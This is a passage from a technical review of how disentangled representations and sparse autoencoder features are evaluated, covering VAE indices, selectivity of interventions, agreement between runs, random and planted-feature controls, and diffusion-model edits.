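| Plain VAE | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| β-VAE | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Lang and colleagues report that models with a higher LSSI consistently score higher on both older measures. In the table, this holds for the top two models but not for the rest. The β-VAE has the lowest LSSI by interpolation but the third-highest FactorVAE score, and DIP-VAE-I has the third-highest LSSI but the lowest β-VAE score. The rank correlation between LSSI by interpolation and either older score is about 0.65. On a larger spreadsheet with 100 columns, the FactorVAE score was 0.99 or 1.00 for every model except the β-VAE, which left little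 variation to compare with LSSI. The β-VAE's LSSI there was 0.25, against at least 0.87 for the others.

The index is much lower on real data. bfVAE scores 0.08 on gene activity in tumours, 0.12 on photographs of celebrities and 0.18 on handwritten digits. Lang and colleagues point out that one gene can take part in several biological processes, so even the true factors would overlap. The index may be useful for comparing models on one dataset, but a low value doesn't show that a code is mixed. The index also doesn't reflect how much the runs differ, because Lang and colleagues average the tables over runs before computing it.

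### Features inside pretrained models

Large pretrained models generally don't have a short code to test. At each layer, a language model represents a word as hundreds or thousands of numbers, most of which respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites these numbers as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For an activity vector x it computes

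f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec,

where σ sets most entries of f to zero. Training makes x̂ close to x while keeping f sparse. Each column of W_dec is the direction in which one feature pushes the activity. Some versions penalise the sum of the entries of f, while the TopK version keeps the k largest entries and drops the rest.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* tested whether these features isolate concepts known in advance. It generated about 382,000 training sentences from a grammar that recorded four concepts for each sentence: voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (three values) and domain (four values, such as news or science). The correlation between two values, such as positive sentiment and science, could be set to any chosen level. The paper trained several types of sparse autoencoder on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and compared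 them with linear probes, which are predictors trained on the true labels.

The probes had the highest correlations with the concepts until the correlation between the two values reached about 0.9, though they began to get worse at 0.5. The SSAE, a sparse autoencoder that learns from the differences between pairs of sentences, gave stable results however strong the correlation was, as its theory predicts. In all the sparse autoencoders, most features were sensitive to a single concept, but each concept was spread across several features, and a predictor typically needed about ten of them before its accuracy stopped improving.

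The DCI scores suggested that the features were clean but split. The researchers expected that changing a feature would affect its own concept and little else. To test this, they took the feature most correlated with each concept value, set it to five times its highest training value, and used a probe on the model's last layer to measure the change in the log-odds of every value. Selectivity is the size of the change in the intended value divided by the total change in all values of the other concepts. The table shows average selectivity for correlations of 0.1 and 0.9 in the training sentences.

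| Sparse autoencoder | Pythia, 0.1 | Pythia, 0.9 | Gemma, 0.1 | Gemma, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

For a sentiment feature, the other concepts have eight values in total, so a selectivity of 0.29 means that the average side effect is about 43% as large as the intended effect. At a selectivity of 0.84, it is about 15% as large. The SSAE, which handled correlated concepts best, was more selective than the ReLU version in three of the four columns but less selective than TopK in all four. Strong correlation in the training sentences didn't consistently make selectivity worse.

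When the researchers changed two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² between 0.98 and 1.00), so the side effects didn't come from features interacting. Similarly, in the mixed code from the two-attribute example, changing z1 and z2 together has exactly the sum of their separate effects, even though each one changes both size and brightness.

The choice of feature may be part of the problem, since the feature that best detects a concept may not be the one the model uses to produce it. Leeb and colleagues found such a case in a β-VAE, where one latent variable tracked scale and another controlled it. Setting a feature to five times its maximum could also push the model's activations outside their normal range and exaggerate the side effects. Under either explanation, the correlational scores failed to reveal the problem.

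### Agreement between training runs

If nobody knows the true features, a tester can at least check whether two training runs find the same ones. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this should be a standard test for sparse autoencoders. They match the decoder directions of two runs one to one and average the absolute cosine similarity of the matched pairs. The average is 1 if both runs found the same directions, even if in a different order.

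Sparsity can make the runs agree, and a theorem shows why. Suppose no two different combinations of at most k features produce the same activity. Then any two sets of features that reproduce the data perfectly with k active features are identical, apart from order and scale, provided the data include enough combinations. For d features, the proof uses k × C(d, k)² examples, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. That is 940,800 examples for 16 features with three active. For thousands of features, the number is far larger than any dataset, so researchers have to test whether real runs agree.

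Song and colleagues first ran tests with planted features, so they could compare agreement between runs with recovery of those features. With 16 planted features in eight dimensions, the TopK version recovered the true directions with a similarity of 0.97, and the standard version reached 0.63. A similarity of 0.63 is close to chance, because two sets of 16 random directions in eight dimensions score roughly 0.6 when matched as closely as possible.

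The two measures separated when the number of learned features was wrong:

| Planted features | Learned features | Similarity to the truth | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With 160 learned features for 80 planted ones, each run contained good copies of the planted features, but the spare features differed between runs. Disagreement between runs therefore doesn't prove that the true features are missing.

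On Pythia-160M, a small language model, TopK runs with 16,384 features agreed at about 0.80. Chance agreement is only about 0.14 because random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly at right angles. Common features were much more stable than rare ones, with an average similarity of 0.96 for features active more than about 27,000 times per million tokens (words or pieces of words) and 0.51 for those active at most 2.4 times per million. Matched pairs with similar directions also had similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of their descriptions at 8.3 out of 10 for the closest pairs and 1.7 for the most distant.

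Song and colleagues go further and treat agreement between runs as a sign that the model has recovered the true features. This worked in their tests with planted features, but runs can also agree on the wrong features. For example, a strong correlation between size and brightness in the training images can push a variational autoencoder to learn their sum and difference in every run, so ten copies could agree perfectly on a code that mixes the two attributes.

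### Random networks as a control

For pretrained models, the equivalent of testing a null encoder is to repeat the entire analysis on a random network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the trained models and to copies with random parameters. A language model then described each feature from examples of text that activated it, and they scored how well the description predicted where else the feature was active.

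In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. Scores fell to about chance only when Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred. This suggests that a random network still preserves information about which word it received, so a feature that is active only for one word is easy to describe. Such descriptions can be accurate without showing that the network learned anything.

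Heap and colleagues found that trained and random networks differ in how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens. In trained networks the spread increased in later layers, as we would expect if features become more abstract, while in random networks most features remained tied to one or a few tokens.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised part of the sparse autoencoder instead. In one version the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, in another the encoder's did, and in a third the decoder directions could move a little. They report these results for such baselines and fully trained sparse autoencoders:

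| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The directions in the third version are only partly random. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which leaves a perpendicular component of up to 0.6 that training can set freely. That is a lot of freedom in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Still, if features that must stay so close to random directions score almost as well as freely trained ones, a high score isn't proof that the trained directions are the model's own.

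### Planted features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activity whose true features were known. They built it from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each example, and gave the autoencoders the correct number of features and sparsity. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. But three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

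When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which applies the same limit to a whole batch instead of each example, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features. In this case, good reconstruction is not evidence that the learned features match the true ones, and it also could not be used to tell the clean encoder from the mixed one.

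*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses more realistic planted features. It has 16,384 of them in 768 dimensions. Some are correlated, and 10,880 belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature (such as "golden retriever") can be active only if a general one ("dog") is. No type of sparse autoencoder was perfect. Matryoshka autoencoders, which must reconstruct the activity from the first few features alone as well as from all of them, recovered the planted features best despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which select features one at a time, reconstructed the activity well without learning the planted features.

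Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training sparse autoencoders with only 4,096 features, since real models probably have more features than any sparse autoencoder can hold. Their matching score measures only how well the learned features match planted ones. It averages over the smaller of the two sets, so it could reach 1 with 12,288 planted features missing. The planted features also follow the assumption behind sparse autoencoders that activity is a sum of directions. They say that failure on the benchmark is a bad sign for a method, but success doesn't guarantee that it works on a real model.

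### Photographs with human labels

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, combine several of these checks. They study features of CLIP and DINOv2, two widely used image encoders, with photographs in which people have labelled attributes such as the pattern on a bird's belly. A feature counts as on or off, and its match with an attribute is

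F1 = 2 × (pictures with both) / (pictures with the feature on + pictures with the attribute).

Attributes are often split across features, so the method can assign several features to one attribute. It picks the feature that best matches the attribute, removes the pictures that feature covers, and repeats this on the remaining pictures until the combined match stops improving. Suppose 20 pictures show a striped belly. One feature is on for 12 of them, another is on for the other eight, and neither is on for any other picture. Their F1 scores are 0.75 and 0.57 separately, and 1.0 when combined.

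The combination counts as on if any of its features is on. This suits the example above, but not Klotz and colleagues' example of one feature that responds to stripes and another that responds to bellies, because finding a striped belly would require both to be on. Their printed formula for the final score uses the symbol for "and", but their step-by-step algorithm uses "or".

A larger set of features matches the labels better by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained sparse autoencoder of the same size. They then test the match on pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as a plain or a striped belly. The features matched to the added attribute should switch on, and those matched to the removed one should switch off. Of the measures they compared, only the matching score and this test reliably distinguished trained from untrained sparse autoencoders.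 Adding features improved the match with the labels but tended to worsen the response to a changed attribute, so choosing the size by the matching score alone would give too many features.

### Image generators

CLIP and DINOv2 encode images but don't generate them. Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many steps. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) describes how Stable Diffusion runs the same network at every step, guided by the text prompt. Researchers can therefore look for a concept in several places, and a concept that matches an attribute in one place may not match it in another.

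*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) looks for features in the part of Stable Diffusion that encodes the prompt, and amplifies one feature before the model generates the image. A successful edit shows that the feature affects the image, but it may work by changing the meaning of the prompt, much as adding a word would. *CASL* (2026) instead trains a sparse autoencoder on activations from the denoising network, uses labels to align some of its features with human concepts, and then changes those features to check the effect. As with RAISE, the labels help create the match between features and concepts, so the intervention is stronger evidence than the match.

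Separating concepts in the code doesn't guarantee that each can be changed separately in the image in these models either. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) gives each concept, such as hair colour, pose, objects or surroundings, its own block of ten numbers, which is zero unless the concept is in the prompt. It trains these blocks on about 1,500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Edits to the blocks roughly produced the intended concepts, but they also changed other parts of the image.

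A tester can measure these side effects by generating each picture twice from the same prompt and starting noise, once with the feature changed and once without. A vision-language model can then label both pictures for every attribute on the list. As a control, the tester can change a random direction by the same amount, because a diffusion model may redraw the background after any disturbance.
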